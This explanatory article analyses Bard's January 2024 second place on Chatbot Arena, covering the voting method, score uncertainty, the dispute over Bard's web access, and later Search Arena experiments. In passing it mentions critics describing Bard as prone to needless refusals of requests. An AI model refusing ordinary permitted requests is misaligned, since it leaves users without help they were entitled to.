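# Bard's second place on Chatbot Arena in January 2024 and the dispute over its web access

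## How Chatbot Arena turned votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two unnamed AI chatbots and vote for the better answer. The votes are used to produce a ranking that AI companies often cite. On 26 January 2024 LMSYS, the university-based group that ran the site, announced that Google's chatbot Bard had reached second place, behind OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and ahead of two older versions of GPT-4. Critics objected that Bard could search the web while answering and the GPT-4 versions on the list could not. How much that objection matters depends on what the ranking measured, and therefore on how LMSYS calculated it from the votes.

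LMSYS says it began in 2023 as a collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. It opened the Arena in late April 2023 and collected about 4,700 votes in the first week, on nine models that anyone could download. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the group's paper on its method, reports about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people on more than 50 models by January 2024. The project later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena.

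### One battle

Chatbot Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The user types any prompt, and the software picks two entries, sends the prompt to both and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. An entry is the system listed under one name on the leaderboard, which can be a bare model, an interface for developers (an API) or a finished consumer product. The user can continue the conversation with both, though most people did not, since the average conversation lasted 1.3 turns. To end the battle, the user picks the better answer, declares a tie or chooses "both are bad".

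Voters see the two chatbots' names only after they vote. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that launched the site, LMSYS explained that it analysed only votes cast while the names were hidden, and Arena's *FAQ* gives the same rule today. A chatbot can still reveal its identity by naming itself or its maker, so LMSYS used keywords such as "GPT", "Claude" and "OpenAI" to filter out those conversations, though this doesn't help if a voter recognises a chatbot by its manner.

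In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.8 million blind battles from May 2023 to August 2024. More than a third ended without a winner, as 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

LMSYS paired entries of similar strength more often, because the outcome of those battles is less certain and each vote gives more information. By January 2024 GPT-4 Turbo had met Claude 2.1, a model from the company Anthropic, 3,053 times, but had met the small open model Mistral 7B Instruct only 144 times. A plain tally of wins would therefore be misleading, because an entry that mostly meets strong opponents loses more often than an equally good one that meets weaker opponents, so LMSYS needed a method that accounted for opponents' strength.

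### From votes to scores

That method is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every entry a single number for strength and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two such numbers. On the scale used in chess, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two entries' Arena scores. If the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and A's chance of winning is one half. If A leads by 35 points, the exponent is −35/400, or −0.0875. Ten to that power is about 0.82, and 1/(1 + 0.82) is about 0.55, so A should win about 55% of decisive votes. A 10-point lead gives A an expected 51.4%, a 100-point lead 64%, and a 400-point lead odds of ten to one. Neighbours near the top of the leaderboard are usually close enough that voters comparing them will prefer the lower-ranked one nearly half the time.

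The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 to every score would not change them. Arena multiplies the raw coefficients by 400 and adds 1000 to make them look like chess ratings, and calls this "a purely cosmetic transformation".

A tutorial, *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), reprints the Arena's code for calculating scores and explains it step by step. The code first builds a table of how often each entry beat each other entry. A win counts as two and a tie counts as one for each side, so a tie amounts to half a win and half a loss. "Both are bad" votes count as ties. A logistic regression, the standard statistical tool for yes-or-no outcomes, then finds the scores that make the table most probable.

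Strictly, the formula gives A's share of the points, with ties split evenly between the two models. With no ties, a 35-point lead means A wins 55% of the votes. If 36% of votes are ties of either kind, as in the battles that Chen and colleagues counted, the same lead means A wins roughly 58% of the votes that pick a winner.

### Why LMSYS gave up Elo

For its first seven months the Arena used the Elo system, the method that chess federations use. Elo has the same formula for the chance of a win, but it adjusts the ratings game by game. After each battle,

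new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is the actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), E_A is the result the formula predicted, and K sets the size of the step. With K at 4, the value in the Arena code that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* reproduces, an entry that beats an equal opponent gains 2 points.

The procedure gives recent games more weight than old ones. That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but it is a problem for a model that never changes, because the order in which votes arrive affects the ratings. When the Arena's own notebook ran the same battles in reverse, several ratings shifted substantially. LMSYS had worked around this by shuffling the battles 1,000 times and computing ratings for each shuffle. This steadied the scores, but LMSYS also used the shuffles to calculate its margins of error, which came out too wide.

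LMSYS announced the switch to Bradley–Terry in its December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update and gave two reasons. First, it had the full history of every battle in one place, whereas chess needs a method that players around the world can apply one game at a time. Second, most models are static, so old battles are as informative as new ones. Bradley–Terry uses all the battles together, regardless of their order. The switch barely changed the ranking, but it made the ratings more stable and improved their margins of error.

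The second reason holds only for entries that stay the same. LMSYS acknowledged that companies can change the models they host without notice, and it began listing dated versions separately where it could. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which it had previously pooled, then scored 1201 and 1152 respectively. LMSYS was unsure what caused the gap. Voters might have preferred the older version, but the mix of users might also have changed, and the older version had not faced the opponents that arrived after its retirement in June. It is even harder to know whether a consumer product has changed. When Chen and colleagues needed entries that were certain to stay the same, they excluded consumer products, including the January 2024 Bard entry, as well as models that search the web.

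### How precise a score is

Every Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and LMSYS publishes it with a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true score 95% of the time. The December 2023 version of the software calculated this interval by bootstrapping. It drew battles at random from the log, allowing repeats, until it had a new log of the same size, and then fitted the scores again. It repeated this many times, and the spread of the results showed how much chance could have moved a score.

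The margin of error on an Arena score shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. Suppose an entry has 3,000 decisive battles against equally strong opponents whose scores are known exactly. Its share of wins will be close to 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√3,000, or about 0.9 percentage points, and a 95% margin of about 1.8 percentage points. Near even odds, one percentage point of wins corresponds to about 7 points of Arena score, so the margin on the score is about 12 points either way. With 30,000 battles, it falls to about 4 points. Real intervals will differ somewhat because ties reduce the noise, while lopsided pairings and uncertainty about the opponents' scores add to it.

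The difference between two entries' scores is less certain than either score alone. If each score has a margin of error of 12 points, the difference has a margin of about 17, so a lead of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

An entry's place in the ranking is less certain than the list suggests. Chiang and colleagues counted one entry as ahead of another only if its whole confidence interval lay above the other's. When they applied this rule to 213,576 past votes, GPT-4 Turbo was clearly first and the March version of GPT-4 clearly second, but the June version could have been anywhere from third to seventh. The developer API version of Gemini Pro, the Google model behind Bard, could have been anywhere from third to eighteenth. The leaderboard now shows such a range, which Arena calls the rank spread, next to each entry's single place.

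### What people asked, and how well they judged

A score is also an average over whatever prompts people typed. Chiang and colleagues grouped the prompts by topic into 600 clusters, from poetry and cooking to database queries and medical questions. The largest cluster held only 1% of the prompts. About 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese.

The results depended heavily on the topic. The researchers took 30 prompts from each of several clusters, gave them to the June version of GPT-4 and to Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. A difference that large is hard to attribute to the small sample or to the judge coming from the same company as the winner. An ability that helps with only some questions will therefore raise an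 entry's score more if people ask those questions more often.

To check the crowd's votes, the team took a random sample of 160 battles that pitted GPT-4 Turbo against two clearly weaker models. Berkeley graduate students judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them, spending three to five minutes on each comparison and checking facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with the individual experts in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of cases for one pairing and 79.4% for the other. The researchers attributed most of the gap to ordinary users making mistakes or missing factual errors. The experts also favoured the stronger model more often. Against Llama-2-13b, GPT-4 Turbo won 81.2% of the crowd's votes and 89.4% and 86.9% of the two experts' votes.

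This is decent evidence that the crowd can tell a strong model from a weak one, but weaker evidence about close contests, since neither pairing was close. The paper also warns that the voters were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may not resemble those of the wider public.

### What a battle holds equal

In each battle, one voter compares two entries' answers to the same prompt without knowing the entries' names, so a bad-tempered voter or an impossible question affects both sides alike. Chen and colleagues found that for the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month as voters became harder to please. But voters' preference between the two models held steady in 2024, when the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

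Small imbalances can still remain. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes favoured the answer on the left in a newer kind of battle that the site inserts into ordinary one-to-one chats. In May 2026 the company added a correction for this bias to its Bradley–Terry fit.

The larger differences are in the systems behind the names, and the procedure does not correct for them. One entry may have a search engine or other tools while its opponent has none. The operator may have added a system prompt, hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Chen and colleagues point out that even a fixed version of a model can run with a different system prompt or a different limit on answer length. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, allows a model's provider to choose the system prompt. Companies also tune their chatbots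 to give answers that people like, including long and neatly formatted ones. The Arena later offered scores adjusted for length and formatting.

An entry's score reflects both its model and its tools. More votes narrow the interval around the score, but they cannot separate the two contributions. With 30,000 votes, LMSYS could estimate the score of a chatbot with web search to within about 4 points and still not know how much the search had added.

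LMSYS openly accepted such mixtures. In March, five weeks after the Bard announcement, LMSYS (2024) published a policy that admitted downloadable models, APIs and finished services to the same leaderboard, and gave Bard and "GPT-4+browsing" as examples of services. LMSYS had also ranked models with web access before Bard. In late 2023, it added two "online" models from the search company Perplexity to learn how much fresh information helps with users' questions. The larger one scored 1080 after 1,500 votes, 32 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model without web access.

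## Bard's rise, the objection and LMSYS's answer

The larger Perplexity model joined the Arena on 1 December 2023, eight weeks before Bard took second place. LMSYS announced on X that the model was "beating gpt-3.5 in real-time queries" about Tesla's Cybertruck, according to copies of its posts on LunarCrush, a social media tracking site. But the model's score from votes on ordinary prompts gave it an expected 45% of the points against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Perplexity's smaller online model scored lower, at 1016. LMSYS still saw "great potential" in the early results. Both models had "Online" in their names, so readers of the ranking could see that they were connected to the web.

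In December 2023, Google put Gemini Pro, the middle model of its new Gemini family, into Bard. It said in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* that it had tuned the model specifically for Bard. LMSYS added the developer version of Gemini Pro to the Arena on 14 December and Bard around 22 January 2024, when it mentioned Bard in passing while announcing two other additions.

### Second place

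LMSYS announced the result on 26 January. Its post, which Analytics India Magazine reprinted, congratulated Google on "a stunning leap, surpassing GPT-4 to the SECOND SPOT".

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT finally has competition* listed the top ten without scores. Synthedia's newsletter article *Google Bard Gets Gemini Pro in 40 Languages and Hits #2*, from around 1 February, gave scores for four entries. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*, from March or early April, after Anthropic released its Claude 3 models, gave more scores, with vote counts. The table below combines the three articles, with a dash where they give no figure.

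| Place in late January | Entry | Company | Score around 1 February | Score in March or early April (votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | OpenAI | 1249 | 1251 (54,141) |
| 2 | Bard (Gemini Pro) | Google | 1215 | 1203 (12,476) |
| 3 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | OpenAI | – | 1185 (33,499) |
| 4 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | OpenAI | – | 1158 (51,860) |
| 5 | Mistral Medium | Mistral | – | 1145 (26,196) |
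| 6 | Claude 1 | Anthropic | – | 1146 (21,908) |
| 7 | Claude 2.0 | Anthropic | – | – |
| 8 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | – | – |
| 9 | Gemini Pro (developer API) | Google | 1122 | – |
| 10 | Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | – | – |
| 12 | Gemini Pro | Google | 1114 | – |

The later article calls Google's entry "Gemini Pro". That entry is almost certainly Bard, because the two entries for Gemini Pro without Bard scored about 80 to 90 points lower in February.

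The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024) noted that Bard had only about 3,000 votes at the time of the announcement, against up to 30,000 for the GPT-4 versions, and warned that the result could still shift. None of these articles gives confidence intervals, but a rough estimate for 3,000 votes puts the margin of error on Bard's score at about 12 points either way. According to Synthedia, only GPT-4 Turbo and Bard scored above 1200, so Bard led the March version of GPT-4 by at least 15 points, which is only a little more than chance could produce.

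By March or April Bard had four times as many votes. It was still 18 points ahead of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the margin of error on that lead had shrunk to about 7 points. Voters therefore did slightly prefer Bard's answers to those of the two older GPT-4 versions, and its higher rank wasn't due to a small sample.

The gap between Bard and Google's own developer API was much larger. Bard led by 93 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 63% in direct matchups, although Google described both as Gemini Pro. Tom's Guide noted that the API version lacked Bard's live internet access. Google had also tuned the model in Bard differently, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of web access alone.

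By early February, Bard had fallen from second place to third, according to the computer scientist Andrew Ng in The Batch's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes, GPT-4 Biothreats, New Leaderboards*. This was most likely because OpenAI had released another version of GPT-4 Turbo in late January. Both versions ranked above Bard in the spring table.

Google then rebranded Bard as Gemini and began selling a $20-a-month subscription to its larger model, Gemini Ultra, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his weekly AI newsletter (*AI #50: The Most Dangerous Thing*). In *13 posts tagged "bard"*, the programmer Simon Willison dated the launch to 8 February, thirteen days after LMSYS's announcement.

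### What Google said about the result

Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that Bard was "powered by the Gemini Pro-scale model" and had reached second place on an "independent" leaderboard. Dean did not explain "Pro-scale". The Decoder suggested that the suffix "scale" might indicate a larger version of Gemini Pro, while Tom's Guide treated the term as the name of an update. Dean may have just meant a model of the size Google called Pro.

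The label mattered because outsiders could not tell which model was producing Bard's answers. Gemini Pro had not looked like a rival to GPT-4. In *Google Is About to Overtake OpenAI* (2024), the newsletter writer Alberto Romero called it "outright suspicious" that Bard had matched GPT-4 without Gemini Ultra, which Google had not yet released. Some people suspected that Google was already secretly using Ultra, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #49: Bioweapon Testing Begins* (2024). Others suspected web access, or found it strange that a chatbot prone to silly refusals scored so high.

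Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the Gemini project, defended the Arena as a test. He argued that questions from academic benchmarks leak into models' training data, and called human evaluation "far superior". He added that it felt good to see the free version of Bard climb so high. Fresh questions from users reduce the problem of leaked test questions, but a question about this week's news still favours a system that can look up the answer.

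Google's official account of the result was more careful than much of the press coverage. *Bard's latest updates*, published on 1 February, cited LMSYS as showing that Bard was among the "most preferred chatbots available (with or without cost)". The votes supported this claim, which was about Bard as a product, including its web access. Critics were disputing the stronger claim that the model inside Bard had caught up with GPT-4.

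### The objection

Critics put the objection in different ways, but the argument comes down to three steps:

1. People read the leaderboard as a ranking of models.
2. Bard could search the web while answering, and the GPT-4 entries could not.
3. So Bard's place above two versions of GPT-4 does not show that Gemini Pro is as good a model as GPT-4.

Press coverage showed people reading the list this way. Analytics India Magazine reported that Gemini Pro "surpasses OpenAI's GPT-4", without mentioning search. Mowshowitz used Bard's score to forecast that if Gemini Ultra was as far ahead of Gemini Pro as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3.5, Bard with Ultra might score around 1330 and be "the clear best model".

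A commenter on the same post also expected a high score but interpreted it differently. The commenter wrote that, with Bard's advantages, Ultra would probably beat GPT-4 Turbo "even if Ultra is not smarter" than GPT-4. On this view, a high score would be weak evidence of which company had the better model.

Bard clearly had web access. LMSYS's leaderboard had a column for each entry's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The mid-February data file, preserved in Hugging Face's *Update leaderboard_table_20240215.csv*, lists "Online" for Bard and April 2023 for both Gemini Pro API entries. The commenter on Mowshowitz's post also stated that GPT-4 had no web access in the Arena. LMSYS had therefore disclosed Bard's web access by mid-February, although a casual reader could easily overlook the column, and Bard's name on the list didn't indicate it. The column also doesn't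 show how often Bard searched.

The objection is only that the ranking doesn't settle how Gemini Pro compares with GPT-4. It doesn't imply that Gemini Pro was worse, or that Bard would have ranked lower without search. But it depends on the unstated assumption that web access can win a meaningful number of votes. If voters rarely asked questions that needed fresh information, or didn't favor answers that included it, web access would have hardly changed Bard's score.

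### Was the comparison unfair?

Some critics also complained that Bard should not have been competing with the other entries at all. In a Hugging Face thread titled *Is it fair to have web browsing allowed*, the user gearunclear wrote that "RAG+Web access" did not feel fair to compare with foundation models. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches for documents relevant to the user's question and adds passages from them to the model's prompt before the model writes its answer. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies build products on. The thread has no date, but its number on the forum places it after mid-February, so it was not among the first reactions.

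The reply in the thread was "Why not?", a request for a reason why competitors should need equal tools, which gearunclear had not given. It left undisputed that Bard had web access and that people read the list as a ranking of models. A good answer about fairness would still leave the problem of interpretation. Even if everyone knows the rules allow some entrants to use the web, the ranking will not show which underlying model is better.

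Romero had already raised the issue on 29 January in *Weekly Top Picks #60* (2024), offering retrieval as a possible explanation for Bard's result. Romero then asked whether complaining about it was reasonable, suggesting that the Arena's rule was "anything goes" and that GPT-4 itself used "stuff that other models don't have". Romero concluded that arguing for or against Google was not simple.

The point about the rules counters the first step of the objection. If the Arena ranks whatever LMSYS enters, people who treat the list as a ranking of models are misreading it, and neither Google nor LMSYS has cheated. This is a reasonable defence of Bard's place on the list, but anyone who accepts it must also accept the critics' conclusion, because a ranking of mixed systems cannot by itself show that one model matches another.

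In asking about GPT-4, Romero challenges the weight that critics put on web access. Every strong entry has some advantage, such as more training data or better tuning, so critics need a reason to single out search. The best reason is that a model keeps its training wherever people use it, whereas search was a feature of Bard. A developer who saw Bard in second place and then built an app on the Gemini Pro API would have got the system ranked ninth.

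Romero's defence is stronger for people choosing a free chatbot, because it makes no difference to them whether a good answer comes from the model or from a search. But the January ranking was not a proper comparison of products either. Tom's Guide reported that Bard had "equaled ChatGPT's performance", yet the only versions of GPT-4 in the top ten were those that OpenAI offered to developers, not ChatGPT with its browsing tool. LMSYS was comparing Google's finished product with OpenAI's models, so the list was a poor guide for anyone deciding between Bard and a ChatGPT subscription. The critics were right about what people could infer from Bard's place, but they had no good case that Google had broken the rules.

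### LMSYS's answer

LMSYS does not appear to have explained its decision publicly at the time. Its announcement, as reprinted by Analytics India Magazine, does not mention web access. Neither do its posts from the next three weeks that LunarCrush has collected, which cover a new sponsor, new models and a leaderboard update. That collection is incomplete and lacks even the Bard announcement, so members of the group may have answered critics in replies that it does not include. There is no record of LMSYS giving any reason for its decision on Bard, including the one it had given for Perplexity's models.

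LMSYS came closest to answering the objection in its listing policy, dated 1 March 2024. Under the policy, an entry qualifies for the leaderboard if the public can download it, reach it through an API or use it as a service. Entries do not need to have the same tools. Bard, one of the policy's examples, was therefore eligible, as was GPT-4 with browsing, which would have been Bard's fairest opponent.

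The policy also left LMSYS a good deal of discretion. LMSYS promised to list a new entry once its rating "stabilizes" but set no minimum number of votes, so it is hard to say whether Bard's 3,000 would have been enough. It described its choice of models to add as "rather ad-hoc" and based on what the community seemed to want.

It is unclear whether the clause about services was in the first version. LMSYS last updated the policy on 31 May 2024, and the surviving page has clearly changed since March because it refers to more than 800,000 votes. LMSYS had counted 300,000 in mid-February and did not announce 800,000 until 26 April. The clause's example of "Bard" may be older wording, since Google had already dropped that name, but LMSYS also used "Gemini/Bard" elsewhere on the page. LMSYS could have written the clause within five weeks of the dispute or as late as the end of May.

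In either case, Romero's "anything goes" described LMSYS's practice in January, before the policy existed. The best evidence is that LMSYS had ranked Perplexity's models alongside models without web access well before Google could benefit from the practice, so LMSYS is unlikely to have relaxed its standards for Bard.

The policy did less to prevent people from misreading the list. LMSYS named three kinds of entry, then wrote that it would call all of them "publicly released models". Under that usage, both Bard and GPT-4 with a browser attached are models, so readers who took the leaderboard for a ranking of models were using the word as LMSYS did. The Arena did not open a separate ranking for systems with web access until 2025.

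## How far web access changes blind votes

Web access was only one of several differences that could explain Bard's 93-point lead over the developer API for Gemini Pro. The Arena's researchers published a better comparison in 2025, using one model with and without search.

### How Bard differed from the API entries

Bard may have run a newer model than the API version from December, since The Decoder reported in January that Google had given Bard a new one. Google had also tuned Bard's model for "understanding, summarizing, reasoning, coding and planning", all of which can win votes without web search. Synthedia thought such tuning probably explained the gap, because the Arena tests chat and Google had optimised Bard for it.

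The commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter who raised Bard's web access also wrote that the API entries often opened with a single sentence or even a single word, while Bard split a question into subtopics and went through each. This is one user's impression, and the commenter gave no counts. If it is right, a curt first reply would often have decided the vote, since most Arena conversations ended after one exchange.

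LMSYS also had more control over the API version. In a copy of the Arena's software on Hugging Face, the Gemini function sets the randomness and maximum length of the answers and turns off Google's blocking in four safety categories. The Bard function sends only the model's name and the conversation. The copy is undated, and LMSYS may have run different code in January. If it did use these settings, Bard was more likely than the API version to refuse a request, which would have lost it votes.

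### How search could raise a score

An invented example shows how much search might be worth. Suppose two entries are equally good except that one can search. Suppose also that 10% of prompts need fresh facts, and that the searching entry wins 80% of those and half of the rest. Its overall share of wins is then

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.53

A 53% share corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(0.53/0.47), or about 21 points. The table repeats the calculation for other invented values, again assuming the two entries split the remaining prompts evenly.

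| Prompts that need fresh facts | Searching entry wins 60% of them | Wins 80% | Wins all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 10 points | 17 points |
| 10% | 7 points | 21 points | 35 points |
| 25% | 17 points | 53 points | 89 points |

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on which row is realistic. It used a language model to classify a sample of 100 prompts from the Text Arena, the general chat ranking, and found that 25% asked for current facts about real people, events or products. A model can answer many such questions from its training data, so the share that needs a search is probably lower.

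Even if a quarter of prompts had needed fresh facts and Bard had won every one of them, search would have added only 89 points, less than the 93-point gap between Bard and the API version. Search alone is therefore very unlikely to explain that gap, and the newer model, the tuning or the longer answers must have contributed. Bard's lead over the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was only about 18 points, and several plausible scenarios in the table would give search an effect of about that size.

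### One model with and without search

In spring 2025, Miroyan and colleagues directly tested how web access affects votes in the Text Arena, using Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which Google had released that March. They matched the version that had Google Search only against the version that didn't. They hid the search version's citations so that voters would not favor it just for showing sources.

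They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro without search against the search systems in the Search Arena, where every regular entry can search the web and users know it. The table gives the vote counts, and its last two columns convert them to Arena points, again counting ties as half-wins.

| | Battles | Votes for search | Votes for no search | Ties | Search's share of points | Search's lead (95% interval) |
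|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Arena | 544 | 143 | 156 | 245 | 48.8% | −8 points (−30 to +13) |
| Search Arena | 315 | 126 | 90 | 99 | 55.7% | +40 points (+8 to +72) |

Search made no detectable difference on ordinary prompts. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that it "does not hurt performance in non-search settings". That is a little too strong, since these votes are consistent with anything from a 30-point loss to a 13-point gain. Narrowing the margin of error from about 22 points to 5 would take roughly 10,000 battles.

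The reported p-values are 0.244 for the Text Arena and 0.009 for the Search Arena. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if voters had no preference. These figures match one-sided binomial tests on the votes that picked a winner, which count only results lopsided in the direction that occurred. In the Text Arena that direction was against search, so the researchers are unlikely to have expected it. Two-sided tests, which count lopsided results in either direction, give about 0.49 and 0.017. The conclusions still hold, but the Search Arena evidence is weaker than 0.009 suggests.

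#### Which prompts search helped with

The result in the Text Arena was even overall but varied by kind of prompt. Miroyan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort the prompts by what the user wanted. Voters preferred the version with search for factual lookups, such as who invented something or when an event happened (p = 0.012), and leaned towards it for requests to combine information from several sources (p = 0.095). They leaned towards the version without search for text processing, such as translating or rewriting a passage (p = 0.077). Analysis, creative writing and practical guidance produced many ties.

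If these p-values are also one-sided, they should be doubled, to 0.024, 0.19 and 0.15. With eight categories, one or two results of this size could easily occur by chance, so the findings on text processing and on pulling information together are weak. The finding on factual lookups is much stronger because the Search Arena votes went in the same direction, with a p-value of 0.00006.

The reason voters preferred the searching version on factual questions is less clear. Miroyan and colleagues credit its precise data, dates and names. A language model they used to look for such details found them in 53.8% of the searching version's answers to factual lookups and 41% of the other version's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.26). For text processing, they suggest that the version without search benefited from using more lists and headings. These appeared in 74.4% of its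 answers and 56.4% of the searching version's, but that difference wasn't significant either.

Automated tests of Gemini models had similar results. Search raised the models' accuracy to around 90% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But the same models scored lower with search than without it on ArenaHard-v2, a set of difficult Text Arena prompts where another AI judges the answers.

#### What the Search Arena result measured

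The 40-point gap in the Search Arena doesn't measure how much search helps Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the version without search was competing against other systems, many of them weaker than the version with search. The version with search scored 1151, while the average for all twelve systems was about 1069. If the version without search met all twelve equally often, its score would have been about 1029, some 120 points below the version with search. If it met only the top three, the difference would be closer to 50. The margin of error on the votes adds about 30 points either way, so both estimates are very rough, but they are larger than any benefit consistent with the Text Arena votes.

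The difference in prompts probably accounts for much of this. In the samples that Miroyan and colleagues checked, 61% of Search Arena prompts were requests for current facts, compared with 25% of Text Arena prompts. Text Arena users asked more often for help with programming (23% against 8%) and creative writing (20% against 5%). People who choose a search tool may also judge outdated answers more harshly.

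### Length, formatting and citations

Search can also change how an answer looks. A system that has read several web pages may write longer answers and include links, and voters may like that whether or not the information is better. Researchers can estimate how strongly such features are associated with votes by adding them to the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the Arena did this in August 2024, calling the method style control.

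Style control adds a term for each feature to the difference between the two entries' strengths. With length as the only feature, the formula is

log-odds that A wins = (b_A − b_B) + g × z

where b_A and b_B are the entries' strengths, z is the difference in length between the two answers, and g is the weight that voters appear to give it. The regression estimates the strengths and g together. The difference in length is relative:

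(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, measured in tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. A one-sentence reply of 20 tokens and a full answer of 300 give 0.875, close to the maximum of 1. LMSYS then puts all the features on a common scale so that it can compare their weights.

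Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the features were scaled by standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of decisive votes between otherwise equal entries. That equals a rating lead of about 43 points, more than twice Bard's lead over the March version of GPT-4. Adjusting for all four features moved OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

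LMSYS could not have used this method to remove the effect of web access from Bard's score. The regression can separate length from strength because the same entry gives longer answers in some battles than in others. Bard always had web access, so a term for it would vary exactly with the term for Bard's own strength, and the regression could not separate the two effects. LMSYS would have needed to list the same model with and without search, or to record which answers had used it.

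#### Voters and citations

In April 2025, Arena applied the same method to about 7,000 Search Arena votes and found a weight of 0.255 for length and 0.234 for the number of citations. Both remained significant when the regression included all the features. With about 12,000 votes, Miroyan and colleagues later found 0.334 for length and 0.209 for citations. Length mattered less for factual lookups, where its weight was 0.156, presumably because people looking up a fact want a short answer.

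Miroyan and colleagues then took about 100 conversations from each of eight categories, downloaded the cited pages and had a Gemini model judge whether each page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim it was cited for. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations (a weight of 0.273) almost as much as supporting ones (0.285), which suggests that few voters opened the links. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

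That reading needs some caution because the judge was a language model, although human experts checked a sample of its verdicts. More importantly, the analysis is observational. Answers with many citations may also cover more ground, and voters may have been rewarding that. King, Miroyan and Wu told general readers in *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference* that more citations make a model more likely to win, but the research paper, which King and Miroyan also co-wrote, calls its analysis of votes "purely correlational rather than causal". LMSYS gave a similar warning about length, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

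The votes are also noisy. Three experts reviewed 100 Search Arena battles and, excluding ties, agreed with the original user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement is about taste, because only the person who asked a question knows exactly what they wanted.

### Applying the results to January 2024

The Text Arena experiment is the closest available match for Bard's situation because it used the same kind of blind vote in the general chat ranking, and voters had no particular reason to expect a web search. The finding that search helps mainly with factual questions probably applies to January 2024 too, since it depends on what people ask and what a model can't answer without search.

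The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. The experiment tested a model within months of its release, so the model's training data covered most of what people asked about. The two GPT-4 versions that Bard overtook had training data ending in September 2021, more than two years before the votes. They would have lacked the information to answer many more questions, and a rival with search would have gained a larger advantage on each. The Gemini Pro API entries had more recent training data, so search would have given Bard a smaller advantage over them.

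However, Bard may have been worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at deciding when to search and at using the results. Perplexity's online models also had web access, but they did not rank above GPT-3.5 Turbo.

It is also unknown whether voters saw Bard's sources. The Arena code on Hugging Face uses only the text of Bard's reply, without a separate list of sources, but that text could have contained links. Links may have won Bard some votes, since replies with citations tend to get more votes even when the citations are irrelevant. If the text had no links, the experiment with hidden citations is the better guide to how web access affected Bard's votes.

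For web search to explain all of Bard's 18-point rating lead over the March version of GPT-4, Bard would have needed to win about 60% of the points on prompts that required fresh facts if those were a quarter of all prompts, or 76% if they were a tenth. Either is plausible given the age of GPT-4's training data. To explain Bard's lead of about 45 points over the June version, Bard would have needed 76% of the points if a quarter of prompts required fresh facts. If only a tenth did, even winning every one would have left 10 points of the lead unexplained.

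## How the Arena later separated unlike entries

In the years after the Bard dispute, the Arena's operators gave entries more precise names and opened separate rankings for systems with tools. They also tightened their rules after Meta entered a model that differed from the one it released.

### What an entry can be

People consult rankings with different questions in mind, and models, developer APIs and finished products each suit a different one.

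| Entry | What voters compare | Question the ranking answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model with known weights and settings | The model alone, under conditions that others can reproduce | Which model is more capable? |
| Developer API | The service that a company sells to programmers | Which one should I build on? |
| Finished product | A model together with its search engine, hidden instructions and other tools | Which one should I use? |

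A model's answers depend on its settings as well as its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Arena ranks two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that store the same weights at different levels of precision. In September 2025, Arena also gave separate names to versions of the image model Seedream 4 that ran on different companies' servers.

Google did not publish Gemini Pro's weights, so LMSYS could rank it only through an API or inside Bard.

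### A separate ranking for search

For more than a year after Bard's rise, systems with web access stayed in the general ranking. In spring 2024, Tom's Guide still warned that the Arena "can favor models with live internet access" and gave Google's Gemini Pro as the example.

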